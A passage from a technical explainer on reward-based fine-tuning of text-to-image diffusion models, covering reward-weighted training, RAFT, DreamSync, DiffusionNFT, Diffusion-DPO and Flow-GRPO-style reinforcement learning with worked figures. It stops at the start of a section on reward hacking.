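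The loss of quality is clearer in FID, measured on captions of ordinary photographs. The last column is the reward model's average score on the 120 test prompts.

| Training images | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Plus unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Plus LAION images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

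Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the extra generated images reversed almost half of that increase, and adding the LAION images reversed most of the rest, without lowering the reward. However, these LAION images came from the same narrow top-scoring group that Taylor and colleagues later audited, so they did more to preserve general image quality than variety of style.

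Some of the tuned model's images were oversaturated, repeated the same object or varied little for a given prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the labellers had approved similar oversaturated images, which can still correctly match a prompt such as "A green colored dog".

They also tried using the reward model only to select images, generating 16 per prompt with the original model and keeping the four with the highest rewards. Raters judged that the tuned model's images matched the prompt better on 20% of prompts and the selected images did on 10%, again counting only prompts where at least seven raters agreed. For quality, they preferred the tuned model's images on 3% and the selected images on 20%. Selection therefore gave much of the benefit with less loss of quality, but it requires generating four times as many images every time someone uses the generator.

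### How much the reward should count

Lee and colleagues used the reward itself as the weight. A common alternative makes the weight of image $i$ proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours the best images. For four images with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the weights are:

| $\beta$ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
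|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

This $\beta$ plays the same role as the strength of the KL penalty. If a developer draws enough images from the reference model and fits the weighted set perfectly, the resulting distribution maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference. A low $\beta$ gives higher rewards but makes training depend on very few images. With $\beta = 0.5$, one image in four provides 86% of the training signal, so a single reward-model error can do a lot of harm.

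### Keeping only the best image

As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best image. The method then becomes rejection sampling, which draws $n$ images for each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, trains on those images with the ordinary loss, and repeats with the improved model. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) proposed this loop for both language models and image generators.

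Larger values of $n$ bring diminishing returns. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ images lies this far above the average:

| Images per prompt | Standard deviations above average | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 |

Each doubling of $n$, the number of samples per prompt, requires twice as many extra samples as the one before and adds less reward. Dong and colleagues show that, for bounded rewards, the gain can grow no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. In their experiment with a language model, which fits this pattern, training raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.18 with eight samples per prompt and to 2.33 with 32.

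Repeating the loop achieves the same gain with fewer images. If the model learns the distribution of best-of-4 images perfectly, the best of four images from the new model is equivalent to the best of 16 from the old one. Two rounds therefore use eight images per prompt to match one round with 16, and three rounds use 12 to match one round with 64. Real models learn each round imperfectly, so the actual gains are smaller.

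Dong and colleagues tested *RAFT* on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 256×256, a size the model drew badly after later training at 512×512. They used ten words such as "airplane" and "frog" as prompts and LAION's aesthetic predictor as the reward. The average score rose from 4.63 to 6.14. Training took 8.4 minutes on one GPU, compared with 415 minutes for DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models that reached similar scores. This is strong evidence that the method is fast, but the same predictor selected the training images and scored the results. The task may also have been easy, since the model had already learned to draw at this size before the 512×512 training.

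### DreamSync's two filters

*RAFT* keeps the best image for every prompt, even if all of them are bad. *DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) required images to pass two tests. Google's language model PaLM 2 wrote 28,250 prompts and about ten questions to check the images for each. The generator drew eight images per prompt, and one vision-language model answered the questions while another scored how attractive the images were. An image passed if it got at least 90% of the questions right and scored at least 0.6 for attractiveness. The team kept only the most attractive passing image for each prompt, which prevented easy prompts from dominating the training set, and dropped prompts with no passing image.

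In the first round, a little over a quarter of the prompts produced a usable image, and the share grew as the model improved. Sun and colleagues stopped after three rounds because the gains were shrinking. For SDXL, the share of images that matched the prompt on every question in TIFA, a benchmark of this kind, rose from 45.5% to 49.2%, and the aesthetic score rose from 60.9 to 64.3. People who answered similar questions about images for 1,060 other prompts found 74.3% of the requested details correct, up from 70.9%. The human result matters most because the model that judged the images on TIFA had also filtered the training images.

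After one round, filtering only for visual appeal raised the visual appeal score by 0.8 points, and filtering for both appeal and match to the prompt raised it by 1.9. Sun and colleagues suggest that images that match the prompt may also be more appealing.

*DreamSync* can't teach a model to draw something the model never gets right. If 10% of the images for a prompt are good enough, eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is 8%. For "the eye of the planet Jupiter", SDXL drew a human eye, and three rounds of training added features of Jupiter without producing a fully correct picture.

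### Stable training that ignores failures

These methods are easy to build because each round is ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of images. Any scorer will do, including a person or a program that gives only yes-or-no judgments. The developer can generate, score and train in separate steps, with only one model in memory at a time. Dong and colleagues point out that the developer can also inspect the selected images before training on them. If those images all have glowing skin or garbled lettering, the reward model has a flaw that the developer can fix before training.

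The loss also cannot fall below zero, because it adds up squared errors with weights that are never negative. If bad images were given negative weights to teach the model to avoid them, the model could lower its loss without limit by making ever larger errors on those images, and training would soon break down.

In exchange for this stability, the methods learn little from failures. Best-of-8 selection discards seven of every eight images, along with any information about what was wrong with them. Reward-weighted training still treats a bad image with a reward of 0.1 as an example to imitate, but gives it little weight. Under both methods, six-fingered hands become rarer only because other images become more common. This may be one reason DDPO, which penalises low-reward images, beat reward-weighted training in its developers' own comparison.

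### Why repetition narrows the output

Selection reduces variety even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Take an image whose reward is higher than that of a fraction $F$ of the model's output for the same prompt. Best-of-$n$ selection multiplies its frequency by

$$n\,F^{\,n-1}$$

With $n=4$, an image of median quality becomes half as common. After a second perfect round, equivalent to $n=16$, it is 1/2,048 as common as at the start. An image better than 75% of the original output becomes 1.7 times as common after the first round, but only about one-fifth as common as at the start after the second.

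Reward-weighted training and rejection sampling make low-reward images rarer, which is desirable when those images are broken. But if a reward model scores photographs slightly higher than pencil sketches, a few rounds of training can make sketches very rare for prompts that don't specify a style. Mixing in real images, as Lee and colleagues did, slows this narrowing, and so does stopping early or keeping several good images per prompt. Drawing more images from the narrowed model doesn't help much, because it has mostly stopped producing the lost styles.

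### DiffusionNFT: learning from bad images too

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, returned to a reward-weighted denoising loss and found a way to use the bad images. They draw 24 images per prompt and compare each raw reward with the average for that prompt:

$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{raw}} - \text{average}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The constant $Z$ sets the scale, and the clip function limits the fraction to between $-1$ and 1. An average image therefore gets $r = 0.5$, while better images get values up to 1 and worse images get values down to 0.

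They then add noise to each finished image, exactly as in pretraining, which gives a true velocity $v$ for the model to predict. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the prediction of the model that drew the images and $v_\theta$ that of the model in training. The method combines them into a positive and an implicit negative prediction:

$$v^+ = (1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} - \gamma\,v_\theta$$

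$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, $v^+$ is the new model's prediction, and $v^-$ is that prediction reflected through the old one. Training $v^-$ to fit a bad picture moves the new model away from that picture. Both weights stay positive, so the loss can't fall without limit.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the old model predicts 0 and the true velocity for an image is 1. The loss for this image is lowest when the new model predicts $2r-1$. This value is 1 for the best images, so the model learns to reproduce them. It is 0 for average images, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and $-1$ for the worst, which moves the prediction in the opposite direction. A smaller $\gamma$ makes these changes larger. Zheng and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ for stability or $\gamma = 0.1$ for speed.

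When *DiffusionNFT* removed the negative part of its loss, rewards collapsed almost at once. The paper notes that training only on good answers works well for language models. The collapse is also surprising because *DreamSync* improved with positive images alone. But *DreamSync* ran for only three rounds and trained on strictly filtered images, while *DiffusionNFT* updates the model that generates its training images after every iteration, so errors have many more chances to build up.

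### What training on the noising process gains

Reinforcement learning methods such as Flow-GRPO train on the sampler's individual denoising steps. They use the probability of each step, so the sampler has to add random noise and the developer has to store the intermediate images. *DiffusionNFT* needs only the finished image and its reward, so the developer can use any sampler. Samplers that add no noise gave better results, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to noise left in the image.

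In tests on four rewards, *DiffusionNFT* was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because Zheng and colleagues turned off classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before this training, so guidance alone would have provided much of the improvement. But the trained model no longer needs guidance, which saves one of the two predictions at every sampling step.

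A version trained on five rewards also scored higher on three metrics not used in training. Its LAION aesthetic score, for example, was 6.01, compared with 5.36 for the original model with guidance. These metrics probably measure many of the same qualities as the training rewards, so higher scores are weaker evidence of improvement than human votes would be.

Ban and colleagues have since used the method to train FLUX.2-dev on Arena votes, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts it to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

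*DiffusionNFT* takes more care to run than *RAFT*. If the model that draws the images copies the new weights after every iteration, rewards rise quickly at first, but training can then collapse. Zheng and colleagues instead update it with a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

A constant $\eta$ of 0.9 made training stable but slow. Starting with a small $\eta$ and raising it during training gave the best balance.

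## Preference optimization and reinforcement learning for diffusion models

In reward-weighted training, an image's score affects only how much that image counts. Developers can get more from the same judgments by backpropagating the reward's gradient into the generator, by training on pairs of better and worse images, or by reinforcing the random sampling steps that led to good images. The choice depends largely on whether they have a differentiable reward model, preference pairs, or only a way to score finished images.

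### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

Most reward models are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. The sampler is also a chain of differentiable steps. If $F_\theta$ stands for the whole chain, which turns starting noise $x_1$ into the image $x_0 = F_\theta(x_1, c)$, the chain rule gives the effect of the generator's weights on the reward:

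$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \left(\frac{\partial F_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0}\, r(x_0, c)$$

The developer changes the model's weights in the direction of the reward gradient. The method needs prompts and a reward model but no training images. Each generated image also provides more information than a single score would, because the gradient shows how changing each pixel would affect the reward.

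Long denoising chains make backpropagation difficult. Computing a gradient through 40 steps requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of 40 network passes. The gradient can also explode or vanish. Over 40 steps, it grows to 45 times its original size if each step multiplies it by 1.1, and shrinks to 1.5% if each step multiplies it by 0.9.

ReFL, which appeared in 2023 together with the reward model ImageReward, avoids most of the chain. It runs the sampler without gradients to a randomly chosen late step and then jumps to the network's estimate of the finished image. In the notation of flow matching, this estimate is

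$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

The reward model scores the estimate, and the gradient passes through this one prediction. DRaFT, also from 2023, can pass the gradient through the full sampling chain. It saves memory by recomputing intermediate results and training only LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to the frozen network. Its versions that need less compute pass the gradient through only the last few sampling steps. AlignProp, from the same year, varies the cut-off point at random.

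Backpropagating through only the last sampling steps limits what training can fix. The early steps settle most of the composition, while the late ones mainly settle texture, colour and small details. A gradient through the last step can easily make skin glossier but can hardly move a cup from one side of an umbrella to the other.

Many useful rewards also have no usable gradient. For example, a detector's count of benches jumps from three to four, and a spelling check compares strings of letters. When a reward does have a gradient, it gives the generator a direct way to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the score can climb quickly while the images develop strange textures. Developers who use these methods need to check samples often and be ready to stop training early.

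Backpropagation makes more sense for generators that need only a few steps, because the final step then covers a large part of the path. In its overview of the field, *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent hybrid for such generators. The hybrid applies reinforcement learning to the intermediate steps and backpropagates the reward through the last one.

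### Diffusion-DPO: pairs without a reward model

A developer who has preference pairs can skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, came from language models, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models in November 2023 as Diffusion-DPO. It starts from the goal of maximising reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The distribution that achieves this has a known form:

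$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two images' rewards, and $Z(c)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. The generator's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model. For a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, the loss is

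$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right)$$

A language model can compute these probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model can't, because countless noisy paths lead to the same image and the exact probability would have to include all of them. Wallace and colleagues replaced the exact probability with a bound that also underlies the ordinary training loss. This bound splits into one squared-error term per denoising step, so the method treats a low denoising error on an image as a proxy for a high probability of generating it.

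In practice, the developer picks a random step $t$, adds noise to both images, and measures how well the model and the frozen reference predict that noise. If $e_\theta$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ are their squared errors, the loss, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* also writes it in slightly different notation, becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(k\,\big[(e_{\text{ref}}(x_w) - e_\theta(x_w)) - (e_{\text{ref}}(x_l) - e_\theta(x_l))\big]\Big)$$

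where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the chosen step. Each pair takes four network predictions, two of them with gradients. If the pairs already exist, the developer doesn't have to generate any images, which makes this much cheaper than reinforcement learning.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on about 850,000 choices from Pick-a-Pic. People preferred the tuned model's images to the original's in about 70% of comparisons on PartiPrompts and about 65% on a second set of prompts.

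### When the loss falls and the images get worse

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two images. It can therefore fall even if the model gets worse at both. Suppose the model starts with an error of 0.10 on each image, the same as the reference, and take $k = 100$:

| Result of training | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
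| Preferred image becomes more likely | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Both images become less likely | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The last result has by far the lowest loss, even though the model has become less likely to generate the image people preferred. It is also easier to reach, because pretraining has already brought the error on most images close to its minimum, leaving little room to lower it but plenty of room to raise it. The two images share a prompt and often a subject, so changes that raise the error on the rejected image tend to raise it on the preferred one too.

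At Krea, Lee and colleagues saw this with several mixtures of preference data. The model increased the gap by making both images less likely at different rates. As it drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining, high-frequency artifacts (unwanted fine patterns) appeared late in training. They address this with STPO, a variant of DPO with a modified formula and an auxiliary loss that reduces the drift, but they don't publish the formula or measure its effect.

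An obvious auxiliary loss charges the model whenever its error on the preferred image rises above the reference's:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; e_\theta(x_w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)\big)$$

In the example, the result with the better preferred image has the lower total only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 26. A weight of 1 would make almost no difference. Whatever formula they choose, developers should log the two errors separately, because they can't detect the problem from the DPO loss alone.

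Lowering the probability of both images in a pair is appropriate when both are worse than what the model now produces, as Lee and colleagues point out. Old votes often include such pairs, but they provide little information about the model's own faults.

For this reason, Lee and colleagues train Krea's model on preference pairs in two stages. They start with a large set of synthetic pairs, most of which include at least one image from the model being trained. They then calibrate the model using only judgments by in-house annotators who know its weaknesses.

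*Towards General Preference Alignment* goes further and draws both images from the latest version of the model. It also questions the Bradley-Terry assumption that preferences form a ranking. A group of voters can prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that. The method, Diff.-NPO, treats training as a game in which the model tries to beat its previous version, aiming for the distribution

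$$p(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\;p_{\text{prev}}(x \mid c)^{1-\gamma}\;p(\text{preferred} \mid x, c)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, only the original reference restrains the model, as in DPO, while with $\gamma = 0$ only the previous version does, so the model can keep moving a little further each round. The experiments rank images by averaging automatic scores, which can't produce cycles, so they provide some evidence for using fresh pairs but hardly test the argument about voters.

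### Reinforcing the steps that led to a good image

Reinforcement learning works with any score for a finished image. DDPO and DPOK, both from 2023, treat denoising as a series of random choices. A diffusion sampler draws each slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network. The probability of one such step is easy to compute, unlike that of the whole image:

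$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

After scoring the finished image, the developer moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0, c)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

Policy-gradient training makes the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. It uses only the value of the reward $r$, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. DPOK adds a KL penalty. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the early reinforcement learning methods for image generators as expensive and unstable.

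Flow-matching models posed an additional problem. Their sampler makes no random choices after drawing the starting noise, so there are no step probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from May 2025, replace it during training with a random sampler:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

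Here $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\Delta t$ is negative because sampling runs from $t=1$ to $t=0$. If the velocity $v$ is exact, $x_t + (1-t)\,v$ equals the noise contained in $x_t$. Each step therefore removes a little more of the estimated noise than usual and adds fresh noise in its place. If the steps are small enough, these two changes balance, and the distribution of images at every $t$ stays the same.

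The amount of fresh noise follows $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a = 0.7$ in the released Flow-GRPO models. It is 2.1 at $t = 0.9$ and 0.23 at $t = 0.1$, so the images sampled during training vary more in composition than in detail. After training, the developer switches back to the ordinary deterministic sampler.

### Comparing images within a group

A reward of 0.7 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. GRPO, a method from language models, therefore draws a group of $G$ images for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

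$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the image's advantage, which is positive for images that score above the average. Training makes the denoising steps of these images more likely and the steps of the other images less likely.

The loss compares each step's probability under the current weights with its probability when the sampler drew the image. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two, the loss is

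$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The clip function removes the incentive to change a step's probability by more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ in one round. The KL penalty restrains the total change over many rounds.

The released Flow-GRPO configuration for GenEval, which Zhang and Liu reproduce, uses 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images for every two weight updates. The run used 32 GPUs. Training images take ten denoising steps instead of 40. They look worse, but they only have to be good enough for the reward to rank them.

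Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the reward model. Sun and colleagues give the example of four images with CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, which have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 give exactly the same advantages. Differences that small may be noise, in which case training makes equally strong updates in a meaningless direction.

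Sun and colleagues drop the group's standard deviation and use

$$A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference from the group's average. With $\gamma = 1$, a difference ten times as large counts 100 times as much. They then divide by the spread of the whole batch to keep the updates at a reasonable size. On FLUX.1 Dev, an open model with 12 billion parameters, this scored 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO, whose drop they blame on reward hacking. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. The released Flow-GRPO configuration already avoids part of the problem by subtracting each prompt's average but scaling all prompts alike.

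A group of images that all get the same reward provides no training signal. If the model succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time, 79% of groups of 24 images contain no success. During Krea 2's reinforcement learning stage, Lee and colleagues continually check the rewards in each group. They remove prompts, or use them less often, when they have become too easy, stay too hard or have rewards that vary little. They also train without classifier-free guidance. Unguided images soon approach the quality of guided ones, and users can still turn guidance on.

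### Cheaper and more informative samples

Generating images takes most of the compute in these methods, and much of the work since 2025 tries to reduce it. MixGRPO uses the random sampler only within a window of consecutive steps, which moves along the sampling path during training. The other steps stay deterministic, and training can skip them. A narrow window also helps identify which steps earned the reward. Ordinary Flow-GRPO gives every step of an image the same advantage, whether the step placed the main subject or refined a small detail.

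RPO, a method from Shen and colleagues, keeps the sampler deterministic and adds randomness inside the network. Attention lets each patch of an image draw information from the others. At a few early steps, RPO hides randomly chosen blocks of patches from one another, which changes the image slightly. It generates two images from the same prompt and starting noise, varying only which blocks are hidden, and uses the difference between their rewards as the advantage. After training, the network uses full attention again.

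On the video model Wan2.2, RPO took 24.1 GPU-hours, compared with 75.4 for Flow-GRPO and 102.3 for DanceGRPO, and had the best overall score on the benchmark VBench. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RPO passed Flow-GRPO's final validation reward halfway through a 50-step training run. Flow-GRPO's best-known result, on GenEval, took thousands of updates, and RPO's early lead may not last that long.

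Another approach makes each group more informative. In *ExploreNet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much the spread of rewards matters by generating 16 images per prompt and training on eight. Training was fastest when the eight had the greatest spread and slowest when they had the smallest. This selection wastes half the images, so Li and colleagues trained a second network to produce a greater spread from the start. This network sets how much noise to add to each element of the compressed image, because noise in some elements rearranges the scene while noise in others changes only details.

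Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, raised its score on unseen prompts from 0.24 to 0.50 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.57 with ExploreNet, averaged over three runs. A single run with uniformly stronger noise scored 0.44, so more noise alone isn't enough to match ExploreNet. ExploreNet with eight images per prompt also outperformed Flow-GRPO with 24.

Three annotators also compared images from ExploreNet, Flow-GRPO and the untrained model on 72 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, ExploreNet won 67% of its comparisons, Flow-GRPO 45% and the untrained model 38%. The 67% includes comparisons with the untrained model, so it overstates ExploreNet's lead over Flow-GRPO. The second network is as large as the generator, so training takes more computing resources, but using the model afterwards does not.

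### What Flow-GRPO teaches

Flow-GRPO's best-known result is a rise from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Zhang and Liu asked how much of that gain the original model's own samples already contained. They gave both models the same starting noise for each of the 32 images per prompt, on prompts that Flow-GRPO hadn't trained on, and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ images is correct. If $m$ of $n$ images are correct, the estimate is

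$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that gets 4 of 32 images right has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of 70%.

Zhang and Liu count an image as correct only if it contains exactly the requested number of each object, while GenEval's official rule often allows extra objects. The stricter rule lowers the overall scores to 0.51 before training and 0.91 after. The last column shows how many images the original model needs to match one image from the trained model.

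| Skill | Original, 1 image | Original, 32 images | Trained, 1 image | Trained, 32 images | Original images per trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
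| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 128 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

Zhang and Liu describe the improvement on single objects, two objects, counting and colours as sharpening. Success within 32 images barely changed on these skills because it was already close to 100%. This limits the evidence, since the success rate could barely have risen even if the model had learned something new.

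Spatial relations improved in a different way, which Zhang and Liu call unlocking. On 31 of the 100 relation prompts, the original model failed all 32 attempts, while the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. For "a dog right of a tie", the original model mostly drew a dog wearing a tie, but the trained model put the two side by side.

The original model was worse at arranging the objects than at drawing them. When it drew both objects correctly, it placed them as requested only 39% of the time, compared with 98% for the trained model.

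One could object that even the 31 prompts were only rare successes that training made common. With 128 attempts, the original model solved 20 of them at least once, so "unlocked" certainly doesn't mean that the model had been incapable of drawing the picture. The better evidence for unlocking is that a relation prompt's success rate after training hardly depended on its rate before:

| Correct images out of 32 before training | Relation prompts after training | Other prompts after training |
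|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |

The model seems to have learned a general rule for words such as "left of". If training had only made each prompt's chance successes more common, relation prompts should have followed the same pattern as the others.

Zhang and Liu attribute the difference to how updates spread across prompts. Within a group, training can only favour some of the images already there. If none of them has the tie on the correct side, training on the group can teach the model to draw both objects but not where to put them. But all prompts share the same weights, so successes with a cup and an umbrella can teach the model to respond to "left of", which then helps with a carrot and an orange. This requires many prompts that fail for the same reason, and enough successes among them.

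A failure that concerns a single word, such as the purple bear drawn as a toy, gets no such help, and the KL penalty preserves it. But training without the penalty made ten prompts clearly worse than in the original model, compared with only one when the penalty was used. "A white sandwich" rose from 28% to 84% with the penalty and fell to 3% without it.

On 200 prompts with quoted text, a Flow-GRPO model trained to spell wrote the text correctly in 64% of single images, up from 19% for the original model. The share of prompts with at least one correct image in 32 attempts rose from 79% to 97%. This second increase was larger for long strings, which the original model had more often failed to write at all.

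### The order in which skills improve

Zhang and Liu also trained their own models, using only 60 of the 80 object types. After 14,000 training images covering all skills, success on unseen official prompts rose from 51% to 56%. This was about as much as the original model would gain from one extra attempt, and almost all of the improvement came from prompts it had already solved at least once.

A second run trained only on spatial relations. The table shows success with a single image, followed by success on the prompts that the original model failed in all 32 attempts.

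| Training images | All prompts, familiar objects | All prompts, both objects new | Formerly unsolved, familiar objects | Formerly unsolved, both objects new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% | 13% |

At first, training only sharpened the model, equally for objects used in training and for new ones. Unlocking happened later, and mostly for objects used in training, so the rule for "left of" was less general at this stage than the final results suggest. A developer who stopped after 26,000 images would have seen the reward rise and might have wrongly concluded either that the model had begun to learn relations or that it never would.

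The results come from single runs on one GPU, with 13 to 17 previously unsolved prompts in each group. Progress stalled after 78,000 images for unknown reasons. The study covers only one generator and one algorithm. The same detector supplied the training reward and judged the images, and nobody checked the results by eye on a large scale. Relations made up 41% of Flow-GRPO's training samples, so their greater improvement may be partly due to more training.

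### Training or selecting

The distinction between sharpening and unlocking matters when deciding how to use compute. If a skill only needs sharpening, a developer can generate several images per request and keep the best instead of training the model further. Zhang and Liu estimate that choosing the best of eight images with the same detector recovers 90% of the gain on the five skills other than relations. On relations, it recovers 41%, and choosing the best of 32 recovers 63%.

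Training can still be the better choice for sharpening, because the developer does it only once, whereas choosing the best of eight means generating seven extra images for every request. If training takes as much compute as generating ten million images, it uses less compute overall after about 1.4 million requests. Selection also requires a judge that can assess images for any prompt a user types, while GenEval's detector only has to check for a short list of known objects. For a small service or a one-off project, selection is the sensible first choice.

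When a model almost never gets something right, the budget should go into training on many varied prompts that share the weakness. The run should be long enough to get past early sharpening, when the model mostly becomes more likely to produce images it could already produce. A small test before training, with 32 images for each of 100 prompts (3,200 in total), shows whether the model fails at each skill often or nearly always.

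### Choosing a method

The methods work well in sequence. DPO can first improve the model using existing votes and little compute, and reinforcement learning can then correct the faults in its current output. Krea 2 and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 both follow this order. HunyuanImage 3.0 went through DPO and then MixGRPO, according to *HunyuanImage 3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts*.

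DiffusionNFT belongs in the comparison too.

| Method | Good choice when | Requires | Main cost | Main risk | Developments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best of several images | the model often succeeds and requests are few | a reliable judge for every request | several images per request | little help with skills the model almost lacks | per-skill tests by Zhang and Liu show where it is enough |
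| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | the goal is better looks, or the generator needs few steps | prompts and a differentiable reward model | memory for gradients through the sampler | rapid exploitation of the reward model's errors | hybrids with reinforcement learning for few-step generators |
| Diffusion-DPO | votes already exist and compute is scarce | preference pairs, preferably with the model's own images | four predictions per pair, plus collecting the votes | both images become less likely | STPO from Lee and colleagues; self-play in *Towards General Preference Alignment* |
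| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, MixGRPO | a program can check the result, or a skill needs unlocking | varied prompts with some successes, and any scorer | many new images for every update | training on noise when rewards are nearly equal | less costly pairs from Shen and colleagues; learned noise from Li and colleagues; new advantages from Sun and colleagues |
| DiffusionNFT | the same tasks, with a free choice of sampler | prompts and any scorer | new images for every update, but fewer updates | collapse if the sampling model changes too fast | a version for average-velocity generators |

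## Combining rewards and catching reward hacking

A reward model learns from votes on images that existing generators made, so its scores are most reliable for images of that kind. Training moves the generator towards whatever scores highest, which soon includes images unlike any the voters saw. The score can then keep rising while the images stop improving and later get worse, which is called reward hacking. A KL penalty slows it, and developers also combine several rewards so that one can detect flaws another misses.

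### Why a rising score stops meaning better images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show how training with a KL penalty turns an error in the score into a difference in frequency. If training reaches its optimum, the probabilities of two images for the same prompt have the ratio

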